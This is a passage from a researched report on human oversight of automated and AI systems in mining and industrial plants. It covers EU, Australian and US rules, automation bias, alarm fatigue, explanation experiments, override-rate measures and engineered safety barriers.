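| What data did the software have? | Each reading, its age, and any warning that it was missing or doubtful |
| How did it reach its output? | Software version, limits in force, and predictions for the options it compared |
| What could the operator see? | The screen as it appeared, including any hidden alarms |
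| What did the operator do? | Accepted, changed or rejected the advice, when, and why |
| What else needed attention? | Other alarms and calls, staffing, and hours on shift |
| Who had set the system up this way? | Risk assessments, approvals, training and earlier failures, with names and dates |

In the invented accident, a basic log might show that the software recommended 3,150 tonnes an hour at 2.10 pm and that the operator accepted seven seconds later, which looks careless. A fuller record would show that the ore data was 62 minutes old, that the screen didn't reveal this, and that nine alarms were active at the operator's other two plants. It might also show that the supervisor had questioned the last three refusals. The fuller record gives much better grounds for deciding who deserves blame.

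As in the Berlin experiments, even a full record can't show whether the operator took in what was on the screen. Asking operators to type a reason whenever they accept advice probably wouldn't help much, since busy operators would soon be entering the same few words. Reasons for rejecting advice are rarer and more useful, as Bagdad's metallurgists found.

Who controls the records matters as much as what is in them. Esso gave its investigation of the explosion to outside lawyers and then claimed legal privilege to keep the findings confidential. Australian law generally bars the use of ATSB reports as evidence in civil or criminal cases, so they cannot replace missing evidence in court. The new EU directive gives injured people more help. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the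 product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

Companies also need to keep the records long enough for investigations and legal claims. The ATSB took more than three years to publish its final report on the train. Under the directive, people can usually bring claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. By then, a control system that overwrites its logs every few months would have lost most of the evidence, along with the version of the software that gave the advice.

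## What do laws, regulators and standards require?

Some laws specify how companies must arrange human oversight before an accident happens, while courts and insurers divide responsibility afterward. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusually explicit about human oversight, but its main duties do not apply yet. Since July 2026, the EU has planned to regulate driverless trucks mainly through its machinery law instead.

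### Makers and users under the AI Act

The AI Act separates providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one at work. A mine that builds a model for its own use is both. The oversight duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 applies to providers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web copy of the amended text, requires them to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The precautions have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

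- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The second item explicitly covers automation bias, particularly in systems that give people information or recommendations. The last item is straightforward for a truck, which can usually stop, but harder for an AI gas monitor, because switching it off removes the protection. A safe state would presumably mean that the equipment it protects loses power too.

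The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The deployer must also report serious incidents immediately and, before using the system at a workplace, inform the affected workers and their representatives.

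Authority and support could matter as much as training. In the invented mill accident, the supervisor had told operators to accept the software's advice unless they could disprove it, so they had little real authority to reject it. A fleet controller who can't leave the desk for six hours arguably lacks support. But the Article sets no test of competence, no minimum training and no limit on how many systems one person can oversee.

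Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though an injured person may be able to bring a product liability claim for up to ten years. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The mill software probably isn't high-risk, but if it were, running it on data from before the ore changed might well breach this duty.

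### Which systems are high-risk?

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale). In the second, the system has one of the uses that the Act lists, which include some kinds of worker management and the protection of some infrastructure.

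The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both. The Commission published them for consultation in May 2026, so the final version may differ. The table applies the draft and the amended Act to systems like those in earlier sections. The classifications are inferences, except where the Commission gives nearly the same example.

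| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gas monitor that shuts down equipment | Yes, if the equipment needs outside assessment | Prevents explosions |
| Machine-learning obstacle detection on a truck | Probably, but machinery law will set the duties | Prevents collisions |
| Slope radar software | Probably not | Radar rarely needs outside assessment for safety |
| Mill optimiser with separate cut-outs | Probably not | Improves output |
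| Pump fault diagnosis | Probably not | An ordinary pump needs no outside assessment |
| Fatigue camera used only for safety | No | Does not evaluate performance |
| Software that gives drivers shifts according to their past behaviour | Yes | Manages workers |

A component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose isn't safety, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A provider therefore can't avoid the classification just by calling its product an "optimiser". However, the danger has to be more than theoretical, and in the invented accident the mill hurt someone only because a separate cut-out also failed.

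Slope radar software that warns of a collapse clearly has a safety purpose, but it would probably not be high-risk under the amended Act unless another product law applied to the radar. The EU regulates radar as radio equipment, and manufacturers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves. Some radio equipment needs outside assessment because it might interfere with other signals, but the Act disregards assessments required solely for that kind of reason when deciding what is high-risk.

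The draft is less clear about maintenance, and a supplier could reasonably read it in different ways. It counts software that detects worn parts as having a safety function if neglecting those parts could hurt someone. But one of its road-traffic examples excludes predictive maintenance that is only one precaution among several.

The listed infrastructure covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not mining, steelmaking or oil refining. The European Commission limits this category further to organisations that an EU country has formally identified as critical. A mine's haul roads would therefore not qualify as road traffic, but a smelter that also heated a town might if its government had identified it as critical.

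Involving a person in the decision does not change the classification of the listed uses, so a company can't avoid the rules for worker-management software by having a supervisor click "approve" on each decision.

### Limits on monitoring workers

Software is high-risk if it allocates tasks according to people's individual behaviour or personal traits, or if it monitors or evaluates their performance or behaviour. Assigning a job to the nearest available driver with the right licence would normally be acceptable because it relies on neutral criteria, but giving the best routes to drivers who rarely refuse overtime would make the system high-risk.

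Whether a fatigue camera is high-risk can depend on how the employer uses it. The Commission's draft excludes systems that employers use purely and exclusively for safety, but monitoring fatigue to evaluate performance may count as high-risk. The drivers who complained of a "spy cam" did not know when a fatigue event could get them punished. Under the draft, the employer's policy on punishment could decide whether the camera is high-risk. A mine that bought a safety camera and then used its alarms in performance reviews could also take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

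The Act separately bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The draft treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover drowsiness detection. It would cover a camera that rated drivers as bored or angry for a manager's benefit. EU data protection law applies to recordings of identifiable drivers in both cases.

### Later dates and a different route for machinery

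The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk AI because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk category | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including worker management and infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

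Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that sells one unit before then can keep selling identical ones. A gas monitor that first went on sale in July 2028 could remain on sale for years without meeting Article 14, and mines that bought it would not have the Article 26 duties either.

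Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the mill optimiser, already have a weaker duty to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate and use it. The original Act required companies to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The Omnibus removed that aim and made clear that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level. A European plant might therefore comply by giving its operators a short introduction to the optimiser, without checking whether they can recognise bad advice.

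The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply directly. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, says the change excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

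The Commission has to carry over Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of a driverless truck will therefore have to design it for human oversight, but the AI Act will not require the mine to put a competent, properly supported person in charge of it. A mine using an AI gas monitor could have that duty. EU workplace safety law already requires employers to train people who use work equipment, which partly fills the gap, but it does not mention automation bias or a supervisor's authority to overrule a machine.

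### What a supervisor must see and do

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) binds manufacturers of machines sold in the EU and applies from 20 January 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely and give it a few commands.

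The supervisor must receive complete and accurate information about how the machine is operating and moving and whether it is safely positioned. The machine must also alert the supervisor to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or approaching, that needs intervention. The supervisor can stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands may work only while the machine's protective devices are operating and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, either directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not run if the supervisory function isn't active.

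This EU requirement is stricter than some current practice. Pascoe described controllers who cleared an object remotely without being able to see behind the truck. If clearing the object counts as starting the truck, a truck built to the EU rules would have to let the controller see behind it first.

It is less clear how the rules fit a controller who supervises 25 trucks. A manufacturer could provide a complete view of each truck, but the controller would still have little time to look at it. The regulation doesn't limit the number of machines per supervisor. In a large fleet, the controller would have to rely mainly on alerts, and their false alarm rate would matter as much as it does for gas detectors.

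Several other requirements deal with problems seen in the incident reports:

- The machine must work inside an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both. The trucks that moved off in December 2019 could not detect people about to board.
- Machines whose behaviour changes through learning must, where relevant, communicate what they are going to do and why in a way that operators understand. The water cart driver in August 2014 did not know that the truck was about to turn.
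- Such machines must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

These rules don't apply in Australia, where most of the documented incidents happened. They could still influence trucks there if manufacturers prefer to build one design for every market.

### Australian duties and guidance

The main binding rule in Western Australia and New South Wales is a general duty to protect people's health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. A business must consider how likely and how serious the harm is, what it knows or ought to know about the risk, and which precautions are available and suitable. It considers cost last, and cost justifies leaving out a precaution only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Wilpinjong mine applied this test when it decided against collision avoidance equipment before the dozer accident.

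Mining regulations in both states add more specific duties, such as preparing a plan to manage road and vehicle hazards. They leave much of the detail about autonomous machines to guidance.

Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, dates from 2015, before the state's current work safety law. It covers planning, control of access to autonomous areas, changes to the system, emergencies and training. A company doesn't break the law just by not following a code of practice, but a court can generally use an approved code as evidence of what the company should have known and could have done.

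The New South Wales mining regulator's guideline on autonomous mobile mining plant is written for manufacturers and suppliers as well as mines. A guideline has less legal weight than an approved code, but a prosecutor could still cite it to show that a danger was well known.

In early 2026, New South Wales passed a law on digital work systems, a term that covers algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and software. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or discrimination. The law also provides for union officials with entry permits to inspect a system when they suspect a breach.

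In a control room, this could mean that if fleet software sends one controller so many requests that there is no time for a break, the mine has to reduce the requests or add staff. It is uncertain whether a stream of alerts counts as allocating work. Software that tells truck drivers where to go more clearly does.

An older state law on workplace surveillance normally requires employers to give workers 14 days' written notice before starting to monitor them by camera, computer or tracking device. Such notice would have answered some of the American drivers' questions about their fatigue cameras, but it would not by itself have made the cameras more accurate.

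### An international standard and American rules

ISO 17757 is the international safety standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earthmoving and mining. The 2019 edition covers the machines and their supporting systems, including positioning, digital maps, obstacle detection, communications and remote stopping. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a mine can bind its supplier to the standard by writing it into the purchase agreement.

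In the United States, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has relied on general rules instead of a detailed standard for driverless trucks. Some of these rules assume that someone is driving. For example, one requires operators of self-propelled equipment to control it while it is moving and to match its speed to road conditions. This rule is easy to apply to a driver on a wet ramp, but much harder to apply to a controller who does not know the ramp is wet.

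A rule that MSHA adopted in December 2023 requires mines to have a written safety programme for surface mobile equipment, which it defines broadly enough to include driverless trucks. Mines must identify hazards, train people to deal with them, and evaluate new technologies that could improve safety. The rule doesn't require mines to adopt any particular technology, and it doesn't describe how to supervise an autonomous fleet.

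American rules also require training before miners start an unfamiliar task. This requirement should cover a truck driver who moves to a control room at the mine. It is less certain to cover someone who supervises the same trucks from a distant city, because that person may not count as working at a mine.

### AI in industrial control systems

In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and networks that control physical equipment, so the guidance applies to concentrators and refineries as well as power stations.

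The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, test it, assign responsibility for it, and keep people and fail-safe mechanisms in place. They are particularly cautious about language models, which they think almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. This matches the usual engineering practice of keeping machine learning out of the shutdown layer. Their advice would still allow a language model to help an operator search for the cause of an alarm flood.

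The guidance also suggests ways to send plant data to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into the controls. A faulty or hacked model could then still give bad advice, but it could not open a valve by itself. A person would have to do that, so the arrangement protects the plant only if that person catches the bad advice.

Besides raising security concerns, the agencies warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Bainbridge raised the same concern about conventional automation in 1983.

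### How competent does the operator have to be?

The rules differ widely in who they bind and in what they require of operators.

| Rule or guidance | Who should act | Binding? | Operator competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Companies using high-risk AI | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support |
| AI Act, AI literacy | Providers and users of any AI | Yes | Support learning, with no guaranteed level |
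| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers | Yes, from January 2027 | Supply training instructions if necessary |
| Western Australian code | Mines | Indirectly, as evidence | Train people and check their competence |
| New South Wales guideline | Mines and suppliers | No | Match people's competence to their role |
| New South Wales digital work law | Businesses that allocate work by software | Yes | No special requirement beyond the general duty to train |
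| ISO 17757 | Manufacturers and mines | Only through a law or contract | No set qualification for fleet controllers |
| US mine safety rules | Mines | Yes | Task training, not specific to fleet control |
| Guidance on AI in control systems | Companies that run industrial plants | No | Keep manual skills and train staff to understand AI |

None of these requires an operator to show, in a real or simulated failure, that they can catch the machine's mistakes. A mine could meet most of them with a course and a signed attendance sheet. Some mines do much more, but that depends largely on their own standards and on how closely inspectors look.

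### Does knowing about automation bias reduce it?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not protect them from it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should regulate the bias directly instead of only requiring awareness. They also think the Act places too much responsibility for this awareness on providers, since the bias depends partly on the workplace.

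The Berlin experiments give some reason for doubt, because many students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis despite a warning that it could fail. But the experiments had no comparison group without a warning, so they can't rule out that the warning prevented some errors.

Awareness of automation bias is only one of Article 14's requirements. People must also be able to oversee the system effectively, with suitable interface tools. A provider whose screen hid the age of its data could hardly meet that requirement by adding a sentence about bias to the manual. Technical standards and guidance can also be more specific than the law. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, already has a guideline on Article 14, and Laux and Ruschemeier want the EU's standards to reflect current research on automation bias.

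This reply is fair, but it depends on what "effective" comes to mean. If providers can demonstrate effectiveness with a list of features, many will stop at a stop button and a warning. A test that plants errors in a simulator and measures how many the intended users catch would be more convincing. A regulator could ask for that result without prescribing a particular display or training course.

### Human factors in mining guidance

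Burgess-Limerick has argued that mining standards and guidance give too little attention to human-systems integration, an engineering process that treats staffing, training and interface design as parts of the system. The Western Australian truck incidents support this criticism because many of the failures were outside the truck, such as an unmarked intersection or a display out of the driver's view. A standard can specify reliable braking and remote stopping in detail and still not prevent such failures.

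A defender of the current approach could answer that general safety duties already cover human factors. A mine has to manage the risk from a confusing display just as it does the risk from faulty brakes, and detailed rules about screens would soon be out of date. The newer measures also deal more with human factors. The EU's machinery rules cover what a supervisor can see, the New South Wales law covers workload, and the guidance on AI in control systems covers fading skills.

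But the general duty works only if the mine recognises the hazard, and Wilpinjong's risk assessment overlooked the effect of adding more dozers. Guidance to reassess the supervisor's workload whenever a mine adds a machine would have made that omission easier to notice, without prescribing any particular screen.

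## Which design measures help operators catch errors?

The law rarely specifies what makes a screen, alarm or staffing level effective, so manufacturers and mines mostly have to work it out themselves. The table lists the main options and the best evidence for each. A field result comes from a working site, while an expert proposal is advice that still needs testing in a mine or plant.

| Failure | Measure | Best evidence |
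|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusable information | Show the machine's mode and intended path | Expert proposal, based on incidents |
| Missing or unusable information | Show the readings needed for a check | Field result from one mine, without measurements |
| Nuisance alarms | Remove needless alarms and rank the rest | Field result from one mine, experiment with students |
| Unthinking acceptance | Ask for the operator's judgement first, or show uncertainty | Experiments outside heavy industry |
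| Unthinking acceptance | Explain the advice | Experiment with factory workers, mixed results elsewhere |
| Overload | Give each person fewer machines | Field result from one mine, without measurements |
| Overload | Remove needless reporting | Expert proposal |
| Any missed error | Add engineered barriers | Field results |

### Missing or unusable information

Many of the people in the truck incidents had a light or display that could have warned them, but they missed or misread it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues therefore distinguish between information that is available and information that people perceive. A good display would show an autonomous truck's mode and intended path without making anyone zoom or search.

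The operator of one remotely controlled drill uses a wireless Xbox controller, and the same control does different things depending on whether the machine is drilling, setting up or moving. An operator who mistakes the mode can therefore make an error. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest using sound to identify the mode, because an operator can hear it while looking at something else.

A machine should also show when one of its safety functions isn't ready. In October 2018, a worker restarted a stalled autonomous truck and drove it up a ramp into the path of another autonomous truck. The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position properly, and nothing in the cab showed this. A warning light that stayed on until the broadcast began would have given the worker a reason to wait.

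Giving operators more information doesn't always help. In trials of remote dozer control that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe, picture quality affected performance most, and motion cues added no further benefit.

AI advice also needs careful design. In the formaldehyde experiment, as described in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), several volunteers did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions. Others followed the AI and the on-screen procedure at the same time, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. One volunteer pressed the emergency shutdown button instead of the button that closed a window, because both were blue.

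The readings needed to check a recommendation should appear next to it, as in the mill example. A program that diagnoses pump faults could show the vibration record it used beside one from a healthy pump. It could also highlight the reading most likely to prove the diagnosis wrong, which might help people like the Berlin students who opened every reading and still missed the one that didn't fit.

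### Nuisance alarms

A technical bulletin from NIH (2022), the US medical research agency, defines nuisance alarms to include those that need no action from the operator, repeat rapidly, or clear almost as soon as they appear. The usual remedy is alarm rationalisation, in which staff review every alarm and decide whether to keep it. ISA (2022), an automation engineers' society, advises them to record each alarm's limit and priority, the action it calls for, and the consequence of ignoring it.

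Suppose a pump has an alarm for a warm motor. If the operator would do nothing about it, the plant should log the event instead. If the operator has to start the standby pump within ten minutes, the plant should keep the alarm and set its priority according to the consequences of not acting.

The main guides to alarm management are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and ISA's standard. According to Emerson, which makes control systems, the ISA benchmarks treat an average of one new alarm every 10 minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and two as the most an operator can manage. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* gives the same maximum, 12 an hour, for all three guides.

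These benchmarks are closer to expert proposals than to measured human limits. A second article from Emerson says they draw largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guides, and Chemical Engineering calls for more research to validate them. The benchmarks are also averages, so a console can meet them and still be flooded with alarms, as the one at Toledo was.

Crews on ships with too many alarms silenced them without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* draws on 40 million events from 11 ships. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that fewer than half the ships met even a looser benchmark of 30 alarms an hour.

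In the formaldehyde experiment, Amazu and colleagues compared 22 volunteers who had unranked alarms with 23 whose alarms were ranked by colour. In the fault with an alarm flood, significantly fewer volunteers with ranked alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. The two groups had similar numbers of alarms in that fault, so the benefit came from the ranking. Ranking made little difference in the two simpler faults.

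The researchers also describe the group with ranked alarms as slower to respond during the flood, but for that fault they measured response time as how long a volunteer kept the reactor stable, so a longer time was better. The result is promising but not conclusive, because they made 31 comparisons between these groups and would expect one or two to look significant by chance. Ranking also has limits, since none of the volunteers managed to attend only to the reactor alarm during the flood, even though a supervisor told them to.

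### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, usually by asking for their own answer first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups it with evaluative AI, in which the system shows evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the experiments on cognitive forcing, which reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, so cognitive forcing can't be relied on everywhere.

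In the mill, the operator could choose "raise", "hold" or "cut" before seeing the recommended feed rate. This would take only a few seconds every three hours. The same step would be impossible under closed-loop control with a new setting every minute, and dangerous for a gas alarm.

Asking operators for their judgement before showing them the AI's advice also produces useful data. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard experimental procedure, in which a person makes a judgement, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. A plant that recorded all three could count how often advice changed a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

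### Showing uncertainty

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes giving people a range instead of a single figure. The mill's screen could show a predicted recovery of 83.7 to 86.7 per cent and mark 81.9 per cent, below which the higher feed rate would produce less copper. The operator could then see at once that the whole range was above that threshold.

*First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of housing estimates in which showing the model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree. But better-judged trust may not lead people to catch more errors, and confidence scores may be most misleading on the rare faults that trained programs tend to misclassify. Before displaying a predicted range, the plant should check how often actual results fall within it.

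### When explanations help

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which an explanation helped factory workers catch an AI's mistakes. Workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 pictures of products for defects such as missing components. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a quality score from the AI. The only difference between the two randomly assigned groups was that one also saw a heatmap highlighting where the AI suspected a defect. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays.

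| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers who followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers who overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists who followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists who overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The percentages are shares of the AI's predictions, averaged across the people in each group.

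Factory workers found 82 per cent of the defects with the score alone, fewer than the 92.9 per cent that the AI found by itself. With the heatmap, they found 93 per cent, and most were more accurate overall than the AI.

The radiologists with heatmaps were also more accurate overall, but they accepted more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The results probably differ partly because a factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with the faultless product and see whether a part is missing, while a radiologist still has to judge whether a shadow is a lesion. This fits five earlier studies of 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

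A newer experiment shows how extra detail can persuade people without helping them check an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw the separate assessments the AI had made from the photographs and from the car's specifications. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed.

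Participants accepted more advice when they could see that the assessments agreed, although agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations made decisions more accurate, but mainly because participants accepted more of the advice, which was usually right. Displaying agreement could also mislead a planner if a pump program's vibration and temperature assessments depend on the same faulty assumption.

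*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictory results on how explanations affect automation bias, and too little testing with the intended users. For now, the most promising explanations point to something the operator can check. A planner can see where to look from "Vibration peak at the bearing's fault frequency, absent last month", but not from "vibration contributed 62 per cent to this diagnosis".

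### What override rates can and can't show

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the quality of oversight as something that companies can measure from people's behaviour. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people change or reject. If a share $w$ of the advice is wrong, and people reject a share $c$ of the wrong advice and a share $f$ of the correct advice, the override rate is

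$$R = wc + (1-w)f.$$

Very different plants can therefore have the same rate, as this invented example shows.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Good system, attentive operators | Poor system, inattentive operators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong advice followed | 2 | 135 |
| Correct advice rejected | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |

A high override rate can mislead as well. Participants in the used-car experiment overrode 30.5 per cent of the advice, but about two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. They rejected roughly 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice, so they were not much better than chance at telling the two apart. In a plant, a high rate may also mean that operators don't understand the system. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) notes that operators used to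 simpler controls may switch off advanced control for this reason.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of the advice that people accepted. In the invented example, an audit of 100 acceptances would find about 14 errors at the poor plant and probably none at the good one. Auditing works for a pump diagnosis, which a mechanic can check by opening the pump, but it is harder for a mill setting because nobody knows what a different feed rate would have produced.

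Review time is another imperfect measure. Someone who accepts a complicated recommendation in one second can't have read it, but longer reviews aren't necessarily better. The Siemens workers took about five seconds per picture with or without the heatmap, but the share of the AI's mistakes they caught differed between the two conditions. A more useful sign may be whether people slow down when the advice is wrong, as the Berlin students who caught the error did.

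Managers should be careful about turning any of these measures into targets. If operators had to override 5 per cent of recommendations, they could meet the target by rejecting good advice.

### Overload

A mine can reduce overload by giving each person fewer machines or by removing work that doesn't need a person. Handwritten shift reports are an obvious candidate for removal, since Chirgwin found that fleet systems could already record much of their content. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues add that routine requests for site access interrupt map-building, which needs sustained concentration.

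Even a small reduction in requests can help a controller who is handling almost as many as they can. In the earlier queueing example, cutting requests from 28 to 25 an hour would shorten the average wait from 28 minutes to 10. A mine could test this by removing one report for a month and measuring how quickly controllers answer calls.

### The Northparkes loaders

The Northparkes copper and gold mine in New South Wales involved operators closely when it introduced semi-autonomous underground loaders. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that staff realised during the preparations that the change would affect every underground task. The loaders could keep working through shift changes, which left more time for handovers, but people could no longer pass through the areas where the loaders ran.

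The manufacturer kept experts on site, and operators listed problems and the improvements they wanted. Loaders had been hitting the tunnel walls while operators filled the buckets by remote control. The machines already had laser scanners for autonomous driving, so the designers used these to show nearby walls in a different colour on the operator's screen. The system could also brake automatically before a collision. Operators had trouble noticing wheel spin, so the designers added a sensor and made the wheels in the on-screen diagram change colour when it occurred.

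Some useful information reached operators by accident. One operator could tell that the bucket had touched the ground because the camera shook. A designer who fitted a steadier camera without asking operators might have removed that cue.

The loaders also produced many fault alarms that helped engineers during commissioning but were irrelevant to daily work. Operators had to acknowledge every alarm, and became so used to doing so that at least one operator failed to react to a critical fault, which could have had serious consequences. The mine then reduced the number of alarms that operators received.

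Production crews decided for themselves how many loaders each person should supervise. One person could control four, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. Some crews assigned three loaders to each operator, while others let any of the three operators on shift control any loader. The crews also found their own way to clean dust off the cameras and scanners, by dumping water on them, while the designers were still considering a built-in cleaner.

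This is one of the better field examples, but the researchers chose it because it was a success and do not give counts of wall strikes or missed alarms before and after the changes. Some other mines needed several attempts to automate their loaders, or gave up. The limit of three loaders may not suit a mine with longer routes or a different display, though letting crews find their own limit could work elsewhere.

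### Human-systems integration

Human-systems integration is meant to make this kind of involvement a normal part of buying and designing equipment. It began in the defence industry, and NASA requires it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues divide it into six areas for mining: staffing, personnel selection, training, human factors engineering (which includes interface design), safety, and health.

The areas affect one another. For example, adding a fourth dozer to a supervisor's screen may require a new layout, more training and longer breaks. A team that considers only whether the software can handle four dozers will miss these needs, and the risk assessment at Wilpinjong had a similar gap.

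Burgess-Limerick and colleagues want mines to require a human-systems integration plan from every supplier of automated equipment. The plan would specify who will do the work, when operators will test prototypes, and how the supplier will deal with the problems they find. The final tests would measure operators' workload and situation awareness as well as output.

This is an expert proposal, although Northparkes gives it some support. A supplier could easily produce an impressive plan and change little, so the mine should also ask for results, including how many planted errors operators caught using the final display.

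### Analysing one unsafe command

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts list the accidents they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and identify when each command would be dangerous. They then work out why a person or program might give a command when it is dangerous.

Take the "resume" command, which the software gives to a truck that has stopped in exception mode.

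| How a command can be unsafe | Example for "resume" |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The truck stays parked on a ramp and other traffic has to pass it |
| Given when dangerous | The truck moves off while someone is climbing aboard |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The truck moves before nearby vehicles have reconnected to the network |

STPA also covers actions that stop too soon or last too long, but this applies only to continuous actions such as braking, not to single commands.

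In the December 2019 boarding incident, the software treated the trucks' paths as clear while the workers believed that the trucks could not restart. An analysis limited to the effects of part failures could easily miss this combination.

STPA would turn this hazard into a safety requirement, such as "a truck must not resume while anyone is close enough to board". The mine could meet this by telling crews to suspend the truck first, but they might forget. Requiring someone to confirm each restart would be safer, though that person might not know the crew was there. A boarding ladder that crews could lower only after locking the brakes would protect them even if they were wrong about the truck's mode.

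Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that developers have used STPA successfully on automated dozers and haulage. That shows the method is practical in mining, but not how many accidents it prevents.

### Barriers that don't depend on vigilance

The locked ladder is an engineered barrier, which prevents harm without relying on someone to notice a problem. Underground mines also use barriers to close off the areas where autonomous loaders run. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found no reports of injuries involving these loaders and think this separation is part of the reason.

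Part of the case for barriers is that they can stop more errors than a better display can. Suppose operators receive 100 dangerous recommendations a year and follow 43 of them, the rate in the main Berlin experiment. A much better display might reduce this to 10. Even with the old display, a barrier that fails once in every 100 times it is needed would let through less than one of the 43 on average. But this assumes that the barrier fails independently of the advice. If both use the same faulty sensor, the barrier could fail every time the advice is wrong.

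Barriers are also weaker when people have to set them. At Jimblebar, the system kept autonomous trucks out of locked areas, but they still drove into areas that light vehicle drivers had forgotten to lock. Controllers sometimes had to tip a truck's load remotely, and trucks continued to tip when the signal light was red. Controllers would not have to check the light if it were connected to the tipping mechanism.

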